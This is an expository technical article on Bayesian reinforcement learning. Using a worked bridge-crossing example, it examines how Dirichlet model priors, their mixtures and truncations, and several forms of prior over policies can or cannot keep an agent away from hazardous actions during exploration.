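# Using prior distributions over policies to constrain Bayesian reinforcement learning agents

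## What a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent believes, and what a prior over policies adds

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying things, observing what happens, and adjusting to the rewards or penalties it receives. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent also keeps a probability distribution over how its environment might work. It starts from a prior, the distribution its designers supply before any data come in, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to operations research in the 1950s and 1960s, when the field was called Bayesian adaptive control, and suggest that it may be the oldest form of reinforcement learning.

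Some methods add a second prior, over policies, which are ways of behaving. A designer who expects good behaviour to look a certain way can express that expectation as probabilities and give it to the agent along with the expectations about the environment. Whether such a prior can encode a safety requirement depends a good deal on what the prior describes, and the literature uses "prior over policies" for several different things.

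### The decision problem

The environment is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition model θ, where θ(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), uses an online shop as its running example. The state includes the customer's age and the contents of the cart, the action is the next product to suggest, and the transition model gives the probabilities that the customer buys, keeps browsing or checks out.

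A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each situation. Its value in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Bellman's equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ θ(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

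So the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Replacing the policy's average over actions with the best single action gives the equation for the optimal value, and a policy that attains this value in every state is optimal. A designer who knows θ can compute such a policy. Value iteration, for instance, starts from a guess at V and applies the optimal-value equation repeatedly until the values converge.

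But the agent usually doesn't know θ. For example, suppose an agent has to get to the other side of a river repeatedly. Walking around the river gives a reward of 1. Taking a bridge gives a reward of 2 if the agent gets across, which happens with probability θ, and 0 otherwise. The agent knows these rewards, and the transition model depends only on θ, which is either 0.2 or 0.8.

| | Walking round pays | Crossing pays on average | Optimal action |
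|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | walk round |
| θ = 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | cross |

Real methods also replace the full prior with a finite set of candidate values, like the two used here. Wang, Won and colleagues (2012), in *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, draw a set of parameter values from the prior and plan over it.

### Belief, and two ways of acting on it

The agent's belief b(θ) is its current distribution over transition models. When it takes action a in state s and lands in s′, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each model by the probability which that model gave to the observed step:

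b′(θ) = k · b(θ) · θ(s, a, s′)

The constant k makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent starts at 50% for each value of θ. One successful crossing raises its belief in θ = 0.8 to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. A failure at the first attempt would have lowered it to 20%. Walking round leaves the belief unchanged, because the reward is 1 under either model. A model that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees, because the rule only multiplies the old probability. When there are many unknown probabilities, designers usually represent the belief by Dirichlet distributions, which keep a count for each possible outcome.

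An agent also needs a way to choose actions given its belief. Ideally, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return under that belief when the value of future learning is included. Suppose an agent is 45% sure that θ = 0.8 and has two trips to make. Crossing is worth 0.94 on average and walking round is worth 1, so with a single trip it should walk. With two trips, it should cross first. If that works (a 47% chance), the belief rises to about 77% and a second crossing is worth about 1.32. If it fails, the agent walks round for 1. This plan has an expected return of 2.09, against 2 for walking twice. The first crossing has a lower expected immediate return than walking, but it is worthwhile because its result helps the agent choose the second action. Having to learn θ still lowers the return, since an agent that knew θ from the start would average 2.54.

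The Bayes-optimal policy is easy to define but very hard to compute, because its choices depend on the whole history of observations and each step can lead to several new beliefs. If every state can lead to every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the number of combinations of state and belief reachable after t steps as the number of states to the power t. With ten states and ten steps, that is ten billion. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that an exact solution is possible for a finite number of steps ahead, but most practical methods approximate.

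Posterior sampling is the simplest approximation. The agent draws one model at random from its belief, computes the policy that would be optimal if that model were true, follows it for a while, then draws again. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit the method to Strens (2000) and point out that for one-step problems it is the same as Thompson sampling, a much older rule for choosing between uncertain options. Posterior sampling can converge on the optimal policy, though possibly very slowly, and it cannot choose an action purely for the information. On the bridge, an agent that is 45% sure of θ = 0.8 crosses on 45% of its trips, and one that is only 10% sure still crosses on 10% of them, even though it expects only 0.52 from crossing.

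### Why anyone adds a prior over policies

Both ways of acting involve trying things out, which is how the harm happens. Pavlov (2008), in the thesis *Towards Global Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons why an agent can't explore everything. It would take far too long, and some decisions carry penalties so large that they "should never be taken". In his example, a football player doesn't need to headbutt an opponent to learn that doing so earns a red card.

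A better model prior could achieve part of this. Vlassis and colleagues argue that domain knowledge in the prior helps to avoid catastrophes that the agent would otherwise have to learn about through repeated trials. But to use a model prior, someone has to state what each action leads to and how often, and plenty of practical knowledge doesn't come in that form. A villager may know that people walk round the river without knowing how often the bridge gives way. In *Towards Global Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart and Pavlov justify a separate prior over policies on the grounds that people may know which actions are preferable without fully understanding their effects. One of their test problems is a system that prompts a person through the steps of a task. A caregiver who knows that person could say which prompts work best without having to explain why.

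Putting the danger into the reward function, say as a penalty of 100 for falling in, works if somebody has thought of the fall and put a sensible number on it. If the only knowledge is "we don't cross there", the designer would have to invent both the accident and its penalty.

Pavlov describes another option, a method by Doshi, Roy and Pineau in which the agent queries an expert whenever the risk of every available action gets too high. As he says, this assumes that an expert is always on hand, whereas with a prior the advice is collected once, before learning starts.

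A prior over policies can also speed up learning. *Global Reinforcement Learning*, a one-page abstract by Pavlov and Poupart, proposes that the agent use knowledge about good actions to learn about the environment, and knowledge about the environment to learn which actions are good. This is less clearly good for safety, because evidence about the environment could also override a view about good actions that somebody meant as a precaution.

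### Three meanings of a policy prior

A prior over policies can be a belief about which policy is optimal. *Compositional Policy Priors* (Wingate, Diuk and colleagues, 2013) describes its policy priors as "probability distributions over optimal policies". Such a belief is a factual claim, and indirectly a claim about the environment, because once the rewards are fixed, the transition model determines which policies are optimal. In the bridge example, being 99% sure that walking round is optimal amounts to being 99% sure that θ is 0.2, and a run of successful crossings would refute that belief.

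The definition needs some qualifications. Poupart and Pavlov read their prior as a belief about the optimality of each policy, but concede in a footnote that this reading fails when several policies are optimal at once. (If θ were exactly 0.5, both routes would yield 1, every policy would be optimal, and their probabilities of being optimal would add up to more than 1.) They regard this as harmless because their method doesn't distinguish between priors that differ only in how they spread probability among optimal policies. In practice, Wingate and colleagues use "optimal" to mean better than every policy the agent has sampled so far, because reasoning about the best of all possible policies takes too much computation.

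Pavlov lists the avoidance of costly actions among the benefits of prior knowledge about policies, but a strong prior only makes these actions rarer. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that walking round is optimal and acts by posterior sampling. It has a 1% chance of crossing the bridge on each trip, and this chance stays the same until it first crosses, because walking round teaches it nothing about the bridge. The chance that it crosses at least once in 300 trips is about 95%. A Bayes-optimal agent would also try the bridge if it had enough trips ahead of it, because even a 1% chance of gaining 0.6 per trip would eventually justify a test. The designer could set the 1% to exactly zero, and then no evidence would ever change it. But the zero would be there to ban crossing and would hardly reflect what the designer believes. It would also force the agent to deny that the bridge could be sound.

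A prior over policies can express a belief about which policy an expert follows. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues) assumes that an expert demonstrates the task and knew something about the world when choosing how to act. Its prior over the expert's policy favours simple policies, and a separate term expresses how likely the expert is to use a given policy if a given model of the world is true. The agent can then infer what the world is like from what the expert does.

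Whether a prior over policies is informative about the bridge depends on that separate term. If a local guide who knows the bridge and wants the same payoffs walks round it nine times out of ten, this is decent evidence for θ = 0.2. If the guide walks round it because of a fear of heights, the prior can describe the guide perfectly and still give the agent no information about the bridge. Even when the agent can accurately predict what the guide will do, it need not do the same. The designer has to decide separately whether the agent should imitate the guide.

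**A base policy that the agent must stay near** is an instruction. It can be chosen well or badly, but it isn't true or false, and no observation of the bridge counts against it. Suppose that the base policy walks round on every trip, and that the agent may not give crossing any more probability than the base policy does. The agent then never crosses, even once it is certain, perhaps from watching others, that θ is 0.8, and it gives up 0.6 on every trip. Looser versions allow some departure from the base policy but penalize it, commonly using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

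Of these meanings, only the base policy is by definition a restriction on what the agent does. The two beliefs influence behaviour through the agent's reasoning, and enough evidence or a large enough expected gain can outweigh them. The restriction doesn't depend on that reasoning, so it can hold when the agent's beliefs are wrong. For the same reason, a badly chosen restriction continues to reduce the agent's reward after its beliefs have improved.

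Researchers use the term "policy prior" in different senses. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a single cautious policy that the agent holds in reserve. At each step, the algorithm adds the safety cost already incurred to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come, and if the sum reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over. Until then, the agent may go to places that policy would avoid. The method therefore also restricts the agent, but by limiting predicted cost rather than distance from the base policy. Its safety guarantee holds with high probability, under assumptions that include the cautious policy being safe in every model of the environment that the designers consider plausible at the outset.

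A designer who wants a policy prior to make an agent safer has to do four things, in order. The first is to state both priors, one over environments and one over policies, so that they can be combined into one belief. The second is to check whether they agree. For example, a villager's advice to walk round a bridge and an engineer's report that the bridge is sound can't both be right about which route gives more reward. The third is to work out which guarantees of ordinary Bayesian learning still hold if one of the priors is wrong. The fourth is to make the policy prior binding, so that the agent stays off the bridge even when it believes crossing would give more reward.

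## Describing uncertainty about the environment with Dirichlet distributions and their mixtures

In the bridge example, θ could only be 0.2 or 0.8. A designer who doesn't know how sound a bridge is would usually want to allow any value from 0 to 1. Most actions also have more than two possible outcomes. A robot that tries to drive north may succeed, slip to the east or west, or stay where it is, and the transition model needs a probability for each outcome. A Dirichlet distribution can describe the designer's uncertainty about all of these probabilities at once.

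### Counts

Suppose an action taken in some state has k possible outcomes with unknown probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. A Dirichlet distribution has a positive number for each outcome, n₁, …, nₖ. These numbers are its counts, and its density at a particular list of probabilities p is

D(p; n) = p₁^(n₁−1) · p₂^(n₂−1) ⋯ pₖ^(nₖ−1) / Z(n)

where Z(n) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. With only two outcomes, it has a name of its own, the Beta distribution.

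If N is the sum of the counts, the mean of pᵢ is nᵢ/N, which is also the probability the agent assigns to outcome i on the next attempt. N is the precision, and the larger it is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its mean. Beta(1,1), Beta(5,5) and Beta(50,50) all have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are about 0.29, 0.15 and 0.05.

When outcome j occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by pⱼ, which raises the exponent of pⱼ by one. The new belief is therefore also a Dirichlet distribution, with nⱼ + 1 in place of nⱼ. A full model prior has one Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action, and each observed step adds 1 to a single count. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) interprets nᵢ − 1 as the number of times outcome i has already occurred. A designer can therefore set a prior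 by deciding how many imaginary observations a guess should count as.

If the guess is bad, a high precision makes it slow to correct. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) simulates a robot that collects rock samples, gaining 10 for a good rock and losing 10 for a bad one, and judges the rocks with a sensor of unknown reliability. The most confident prior had a count of 1 for wrong readings and 16 for correct ones, so the robot expected the sensor to err about 6% of the time, which was far too optimistic. The robot earned poor rewards at first and took about 80 episodes to get close to optimal behaviour. It recovered only because it could continue after dozens of bad episodes, whereas a robot with the same overconfidence about a bridge might not survive its first mistake.

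### Mixtures of rival hypotheses

A single Dirichlet distribution describes some ordinary beliefs poorly. Suppose a villager says that a bridge was either rebuilt last year, in which case about one crossing in ten fails, or never repaired, in which case about nine in ten fail. The designer has no idea which is true. Beta(5,5) has the right mean, 0.5, but it concentrates on failure rates near 0.5, which the villager has ruled out.

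A mixture of Dirichlets can keep the two stories apart. It is a weighted sum of Dirichlet distributions, called components, whose weights add up to 1:

b(p) = w₁ D(p; n⁽¹⁾) + w₂ D(p; n⁽²⁾) + …

To update the mixture after observing outcome j, we multiply the whole sum by pⱼ. This raises the count of outcome j by 1 within each component, as before. But the product pⱼ D(p; n) integrates to the mean of pⱼ, which is nⱼ/N, rather than to 1. We therefore multiply each component's weight by its own nⱼ/N, the probability it gave to outcome j before the update, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Components that gave the outcome a higher probability gain weight relative to the others.

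In the villager's bridge example, the first Beta parameter is the count for failed crossings and the second is the count for successful ones. The prior is an equal mixture of Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1). After one failure, the weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.9, so they become 0.1 and 0.9. The components become Beta(2,9) and Beta(10,1), with means of about 0.18 and 0.91. The predicted chance of another failure is therefore 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.84.

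| Crossings so far | Predicted failure, mixture | Predicted failure, Beta(5,5) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one failure | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| two failures | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| one failure, one success | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that starts from Beta(5,5) would need 21 failures in a row to become as pessimistic as an agent that starts from the mixture becomes after one. This is a strong argument for the mixture if failure means falling in the river.

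A single Beta distribution can produce the same jump, though, because the prediction after one failure depends only on the mean and variance of the prior. The Beta with the same mean and variance as the mixture is roughly Beta(0.24, 0.24). But it puts about a third of its probability on bridges that fail less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, and the villager said nothing about such extreme failure rates.

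A mixture can also link predictions about different places. Suppose the same crew either rebuilt two bridges or neglected both. If each component covers both bridges, one failure on the first raises the predicted chance of failure on the second from 0.50 to 0.82 before anyone crosses it. With a separate Dirichlet distribution for each bridge, the second prediction would stay at 0.50. I think this matters more for avoiding accidents than the faster learning at a single bridge, because the agent can learn about one hazard from an accident somewhere else.

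The predicted chance of failure can jump up or down. The first crossing of a neglected bridge succeeds by luck one time in ten, and the predicted chance of failure then drops to 0.16, which makes another crossing seem worthwhile.

### When the agent can't see what happened

So far, the agent has always known which outcome occurred. A robot with a poor sensor may try to go north and not know whether it moved or slipped, so it doesn't know which count to raise. It has to track both possibilities, each with its own counts and weight. Its belief therefore becomes a mixture, even if the designer started with a single Dirichlet distribution for each state and action.

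Poupart and Vlassis (2007), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*, proved that if the belief over the hidden state and the unknown probabilities is a mixture of products of Dirichlets, it remains one after any action and observation. But the number of components grows by a factor equal to the number of states at each step. Ross and colleagues give an upper limit of the number of states to the power t + 1 after t steps. With two states, this limit passes a million at step 19.

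The agent has to discard some components. The obvious rule is to keep those with the largest weights. Poupart and Vlassis expect this to work well in general, because the weight should concentrate on a few components as the agent learns. But they warn that if the components closest to the truth start with small weights, the rule will repeatedly discard them and learning may get stuck. They therefore propose randomly sampling the components to keep in proportion to their weights, but they ran no experiments.

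Ross and colleagues compared ways of choosing which mixture components to keep, and random sampling did worst. In the Tiger problem, where an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, keeping the two components with the largest weights worked well, while sampling did much worse even with 64. In another problem, a robot had to follow one of two people whose habits it didn't know. Sampling 64 components gave no improvement over the prior, and the best rule kept the 16 components that best preserved the estimated value of the belief. On a rock-collecting task, keeping the 16 components with the largest weights beat that rule, and after about 50 episodes the robot did as well as one that knew its sensor's true accuracy.

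These returns come from small problems where the truth was not a neglected hypothesis, so they don't address the risk of discarding the right component. A rare hazard is the kind of hypothesis that starts with a small weight. If the only component in which a floor is slippery has a weight of 2%, an agent that keeps the few heaviest components may drop it at the first opportunity, and an agent that samples 16 components keeps it only about 28% of the time. Once the component is gone, the agent plans as though the designer had never included the hazard in the prior.

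### Planning with polynomials

An agent can easily update a belief represented by counts, but it still needs to plan with that belief. Poupart and colleagues found a convenient structure in this planning problem and used it to build an algorithm called BEETLE (Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning).

Take the two-trip bridge problem again, where walking round pays 1 and a successful crossing pays 2. Consider the plan "cross, then cross again if it worked, otherwise walk". If the chance of getting across is θ, this plan is worth

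θ(2 + 2θ) + (1 − θ)(0 + 1) = 1 + θ + 2θ²

Walking twice is worth 2 and crossing twice is worth 4θ. Both values are polynomials in θ, as is the value of any plan of finite length in a problem with finitely many states and actions. The proof works backwards. With no steps left, the value is 0, and each earlier step only adds rewards and multiplies by transition probabilities and the discount factor.

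The agent values a plan under a belief by averaging the plan's polynomial over θ. The optimal value at that belief is the largest of these averages, so the optimal value function is the upper envelope of a set of polynomials. Which plan is best depends on the spread of the belief as well as its mean. If the mean of θ is 0.5, a single crossing is worth as much as walking round. Under Beta(1,1), the plan above beats walking twice by about 0.17, because the agent learns about θ from the first crossing. Under Beta(10,10), which has the same mean but less spread, the advantage is only about 0.02.

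A vague prior can make an agent less careful. A Bayes-optimal agent with such a prior has more to gain from testing the bridge, so it is more inclined to step onto it. Ross and colleagues call an uninformative prior "a safe choice" when the designer has no data, but they mean that it avoids slow learning from a bad guess.

The polynomials also grow quickly, since each further step of planning multiplies the number of terms by up to the number of states. BEETLE keeps them small by approximating each one with a fixed set of terms. It also computes good actions only at a sample of beliefs that the agent could plausibly reach, and relies on the resulting polynomials to generalize to other beliefs. BEETLE does this work before the agent starts, so the running agent only updates counts and looks up the best action, which took under 0.3 seconds in the tests.

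Poupart and colleagues tried BEETLE on two problems. In the "chain", an agent moves between five states with two actions, and 20% of the time it slips and performs the other action. In the second, a system has to learn how a person with a cognitive disability responds to its spoken prompts while washing their hands. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 steps. The comparison method always takes the best action for the average model, without accounting for the value of learning.

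| Problem | Unknown probabilities | Optimal if the model is known | Average-model method | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one slip chance | 1 | 3677 | 3642 | 3650 |
| Chain, a slip chance per action | 2 | 3677 | 3257 | 3648 |
| Chain, dynamics unknown | 40 | 3677 | 3078 | 1754 |
| Handwashing, one behaviour pattern | 4 | 1153 | 1133 | 1146 |
| Handwashing, a pattern per action | 8 | 1153 | 991 | 1082 |
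| Handwashing, dynamics unknown | 270 | 1083 | 297 | 385 |

BEETLE comes close to the optimum when the designer knows the structure of the problem and only a few numbers are missing. When the chain's dynamics are completely unknown, it does much worse than the simpler method and also worse than posterior sampling, for which Poupart and colleagues cite a score of 3158. They attribute this to the difficulty of computing in advance a policy that suits every possible model.

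They then gave BEETLE better priors by adding k imaginary observations to each distribution, in proportion to the true probabilities. On the unknown chain, the reward rose from 1754 with no added observations to 3453 with k = 10, fell to 2034 with k = 20, and rose to 3656 with k = 30. They say more informative priors "generally improve" performance, which is fair, but I wouldn't trust an approximate planner that gets worse when given more correct information. These priors were also centred on the truth, so the test can't show what happens when a designer is confidently wrong.

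Ross and colleagues treat the counts as part of the state, so that an unknown environment becomes a known one with infinitely many states. When the environment's own states are hidden, this is called a Bayes-adaptive partially observable Markov decision process (Bayes-adaptive POMDP). They show that the agent can make the problem finite by capping the counts, because one more observation hardly changes a prediction based on thousands. For any chosen error ε, some cap lowers the agent's expected return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The finite problem is usually still too large to solve, so in their experiments the agent plans as it goes, looking two or three steps ahead from its current belief. It then doesn't have to prepare for every possible belief in advance, but with a two-step search it won't notice a hazard five steps away unless something else warns it. Either kind of planner can fail to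 take advantage of a good model prior.

### Building in what the designer knows

Knowledge of the chain's structure reduces the number of unknown probabilities from 40 to 2. In the easier versions of the chain, the designer specifies that the slip probability is the same in every state, so the agent can use a slip in any state to learn about slips in all of them. Poupart and colleagues call this parameter tying.

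Designers often know something less exact, such as a range. *Optimising Learning with Transferable Prior Information* (Sunmola, 2012) distinguishes absolute constraints, such as "this action works between 85% and 95% of the time", from relative ones, such as "this outcome is at least as likely as that one". Together, these constraints can imply limits that the designer didn't state. In one example, a hospital robot's docking action has three possible next states. The designer states that the first has a probability of exactly 0.07, the third has one between 0.87 and 0.97, and ten times the second is at least as large as the first. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, the second must lie between 0.007 and 0.06. When there are many constraints, a linear program can compute such limits by finding the smallest and largest values that the linear constraints allow.

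The agent's prior is then a truncated Dirichlet distribution, which has the usual density inside the permitted region, rescaled to integrate to 1, and zero density outside it. New observations still raise the counts without changing the bounds, but the mean is no longer simply nᵢ/N. The agent could draw models from the ordinary Dirichlet distribution and discard those that violate the bounds, but if the bounds are tight, it would discard nearly all of them. Sunmola instead draws one probability at a time from a truncated Beta distribution, holding most of the others fixed, and repeats this until the samples follow the truncated Dirichlet distribution.

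Suppose a designer starts with a Beta(1,1) prior on the chance that a crossing fails, but rules out values below 0.2. After 100 safe crossings, the agent still predicts a failure chance of about 0.21. Without the bound, it would predict about 0.01. A correct bound can therefore keep an agent from underestimating the risk after a lucky run.

Sunmola's learner plans optimistically, using the most favourable model its data leave plausible, and constraints limit how favourable that model can be. On a small grid where moves succeed 90% of the time, constraining the success rate to within 0.05 of its true value improved the learner's total reward. In another test, the learner had to decide when to repair or replace a machine that wears out in stages. Without constraints, it needed over 50,000 steps to settle on the best policy. It did significantly better when given only the constraint that smaller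 deteriorations are at least as likely as larger ones, which any maintenance engineer could supply. But Sunmola assumes that the constraints are true. If the machine tended to fail all at once, this constraint would permanently rule out the correct model.

Neighbouring states often behave alike, as when ice covers a whole stretch of road. Alt, Šošić and Koeppl (2019), in *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, object that independent Dirichlet distributions ignore this, and that a Dirichlet mixture makes it difficult to express a particular pattern of correlation. The two linked bridges needed only two components, but a road with hundreds of icy or dry cells would need far too many. Alt et al. instead give each state a set of Gaussian variables, which are more strongly correlated between closer states, and convert these variables into probabilities. They report better predictions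 than models that ignore correlation, even with a tenth of the data. However, the simple counting update no longer works, so the agent has to approximate its belief. Learning from nearby states also poses a safety risk, since a hundred safe steps near a cliff edge would make the next step look safe too.

### Zero counts

Some formulations let a designer rule out an outcome by setting its count to zero. Ross and colleagues allow this as long as the total count is positive. Their agent predicts each outcome with probability nᵢ/N, so it ignores outcomes with a count of zero when it plans. Poupart and colleagues require every count to be positive, as does Sunmola.

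Zero counts are useful when they are correct. Sunmola's small grid has 11 open cells, and the historical data for moving north from the corner give a count of 10 to each of the three cells the robot could reach and 1 to each of the other eight. By themselves, these counts put 21% of the probability on physically impossible moves, and replacing the eight 1s with zeros would eliminate it.

If an outcome with a count of zero does occur, Bayes' rule is undefined, because every model in the belief gave that outcome a probability of zero. A program that adds 1 to the count would keep running, but it would no longer be doing Bayesian inference, and guarantees that the belief will converge on the truth don't cover this case. A mixture offers some protection. Suppose 99% of the weight is on a component in which the bridge never fails, and 1% is on Beta(1,9). The first failure eliminates the first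 component and moves all the weight to the second, and the predicted chance of another failure becomes 2/11, or about 18%. So a designer who is nearly sure that something can't happen should express that through the weights, and keep at least one component in which it can happen.

### What a model prior leaves out

With these tools, a designer can use a model prior to describe where hazards are, how often they occur, which ones share a cause, and how sure the designer is, but not which hazards are acceptable. The same Beta(1,9) prior might describe the chance that a robot drops a parcel or the chance that it drops a patient. The designer has to express the difference through the reward function or a rule about what the robot may do.

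A designer might try to enforce the rule by exaggerating the danger. Suppose the bridge is sound, but the designer wants to keep the agent off it and so gives the chance of failure a Beta(90,10) prior. An agent that maximizes expected payoff will walk around the bridge as long as it predicts a failure chance above one half. After watching other people make 81 safe crossings, it predicts a chance slightly below one half and crosses.

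Truncating the prior would keep the agent off the bridge for longer. If the designer rules out any failure chance below 0.5, no evidence can make crossing worth more than 1, and the agent keeps walking round. But if the payoff for a successful crossing is later raised from 2 to 3, the agent will value crossing at nearly 1.5 after enough safe crossings by others, and it will cross. In the meantime, it uses the same false belief for everything else. For example, it expects half of all deliveries over a safe bridge to fall into the river.

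## Writing expectations about behaviour as a prior over policies

A designer who wants to keep an agent off a structurally sound bridge can put the advice to walk round it into a prior over policies and keep the model prior accurate about the bridge's condition. How well this works depends on the form of the policy prior and on the advice. Three useful test cases are advice never to cross the bridge, advice that crossing is worse than walking round, and advice to cross only after the warden has given permission.

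### Counts for each state and action

The simplest policy prior reuses the Dirichlet distribution. In each state, the unknowns are now the action probabilities, and the designer supplies a count for each action. This suits small problems, where an expert can go through the states one at a time.

Few people can write down a distribution over probabilities, so Pavlov asks the expert to estimate how probable each outcome is (the mean) and how many trials that estimate should count for (the precision). For example, an expert might be as confident as if they had seen an action lead back to the same state in 14 of 20 trials. Pavlov proposes the same technique for policies. He admits that such estimates don't suit many real problems, and uses them for lack of anything more practical.

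With a policy, it is harder to say what counts as a trial. Anyone can count how often a robot slips, but nobody can observe an action being optimal 14 times out of 20. An expert who is 70% sure that walking round is best could give the designer the same numbers as an expert who walks round on 70% of trips, but they would mean different things. Pavlov defines his policy parameter as the probability that an action is optimal in a given state, which fits the first expert. But one of his agents uses it as the probability of taking that action, so the expert's doubt about which action is best makes the agent sometimes take the worse one.

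The counts are also easy to misread. Pavlov writes them as exponents, which are one less than the Dirichlet parameters, so 14 and 6 correspond to parameters of 15 and 7, with a mean of 68% instead of 70%. This hardly matters for a common event, but it does for a rare one. In his policy prior, the exponents are 1 for the disfavoured action and 50 for the favoured one. Reading these as parameters would give the disfavoured action a mean probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The parameters are 2 and 51, so its mean probability is 2/53, or 3.8%.

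### Why a soft preference is not a prohibition

Suppose an agent acts on this prior alone and visits the state 100 times. If it redraws its policy at every visit, as Pavlov's agent does, the chance that it takes the disfavoured action at least once is

1 − (51/53)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, the chance of never taking the action is the average of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ over the prior, where p is the drawn policy's probability of taking the action. This average is (51 × 52)/(151 × 152), or about 12%, so the agent takes the action at least once with probability of about 88%.

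| Visits to the state | At least once, policy redrawn each visit | At least once, policy drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 30% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The expected number of times the agent takes the action in 100 visits is 3.8 either way. Drawing the policy once makes the count vary more, because some policies almost never take the action and others take it often.

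Under this prior, the chance of drawing a policy that makes the agent more likely to take the disfavoured action than the other one is about 1 in 85 trillion. Even so, the agent will almost certainly take the disfavoured action within a few hundred visits to the state.

Raising the counts makes an unwanted action rarer but doesn't rule it out. To reduce the chance of one to 1% over 100 visits with redrawing, the designer would have to raise the favoured action's parameter from 51 to about 19,900. Even with that prior, the chance over 10,000 visits is 63%. An expert's report that an action was never right in 50 trials doesn't rule it out either. The parameters are then 1 and 51, and the agent has an 86% chance of taking the action at least once in 100 visits.

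Pavlov's Dirichlet distributions need positive parameters, so to ban an action in a given state, the designer has to delete it from that state's list of available actions. He leaves absolute rules ("a1 should never be performed") and direct comparisons between actions to future work, where he expects to express them as constraints.

### Preferences derived from rewards

Sometimes a designer knows what people are trying to achieve better than what they do in each state. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, work from demonstrations back to the demonstrators' goals, and one of their models derives its policy prior from a prior over rewards. For each possible reward function, they compute Q(s, a), the best total reward available after taking action a in state s. They then assume a soft-max policy, which favours actions with a higher Q:

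π(a | s) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(c·Q(s, a′))

The number c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At c = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as c grows the policy approaches the optimal one. A prior over rewards and a prior over c together give a prior over policies.

On the bridge with θ = 0.2, walking round is worth 0.6 more than crossing. The soft-max policy crosses on 35% of trips if c = 1, 4.7% if c = 5 and 0.25% if c = 10. Even at c = 10, it has a 52% probability of crossing at least once in 300 trips. If θ = 0.8, the policy favours crossing as strongly as it favours walking round at θ = 0.2, so this prior can't express advice that is independent of the model. To push the probability of crossing towards zero in both cases, the designer has to add a large penalty to the reward, which again means inventing an accident and deciding how much reward it loses.

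Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the soft-max form "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their alternative starts from a prior over the demonstrator's policy and adds a separate prior over how far that policy falls short of optimal. In the exponential version, the probability that the policy loses less than ε in every state is 1 − e^(−cε). With c = 5, there is a 5% chance that a guide is giving up more than 0.6 in at least one state. The size of this loss seems a better thing to ask an expert about. A villager could estimate how much the guide gives up by being cautious, but would struggle to put a value on c in a soft-max formula.

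### Using the prior to guide a search

In larger problems nobody can list the states, let alone supply counts for them. Wingate, Goodman and colleagues, in *Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors* (2011), let the designer describe the general form of a good policy and leave the details to a search. They write V(π) for the expected total reward of a policy, which they estimate by running it several times. They then treat return as though it were evidence. An imaginary event R = 1 has a probability proportional to exp(V(π)) under policy π, so Bayes' rule gives

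p(π | R = 1) ∝ p(π) · exp(V(π))

Suppose the prior gives 99% to always walking round and 1% to always crossing, and θ is known to be 0.8. For a single trip, walking round has value 1 and crossing has value 1.6, and the posterior probability of crossing is 1.8%. For ten trips, the values are 10 and 16, and that probability rises to 80%. It rises because more reward is at stake, although the agent has learned nothing new about the bridge. An advantage of 13.8 units of return is enough to cancel prior odds of a million to one against a policy.

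The units of reward also matter, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but greatly reduces the prior's influence. In *Compositional Policy Priors*, Wingate and colleagues themselves say that likelihoods of this kind are often "ad hoc".

The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a complicated distribution by making many small random changes. It starts with a policy drawn from the prior. At each step it proposes a change to either the policy or the parameters of the prior. It evaluates the policy if that has changed, then accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. When each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, this rule always accepts a move to a higher posterior probability, and accepts a move to a lower one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to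 the old. In the single-trip example, it would accept a proposed switch from walking to crossing 1.8% of the time.

This procedure is a poor way to enforce a rule because the algorithm has to evaluate a policy before it can reject it. That is harmless in a simulator, but evaluating a policy that crosses a real bridge means crossing it. The algorithm also returns the highest-value policy in the sequence, however low its prior probability. Wingate and colleagues want this result, since they use the prior to find good policies sooner, and they suggest a way to remove the prior's influence by tempering if it distorts the answer.

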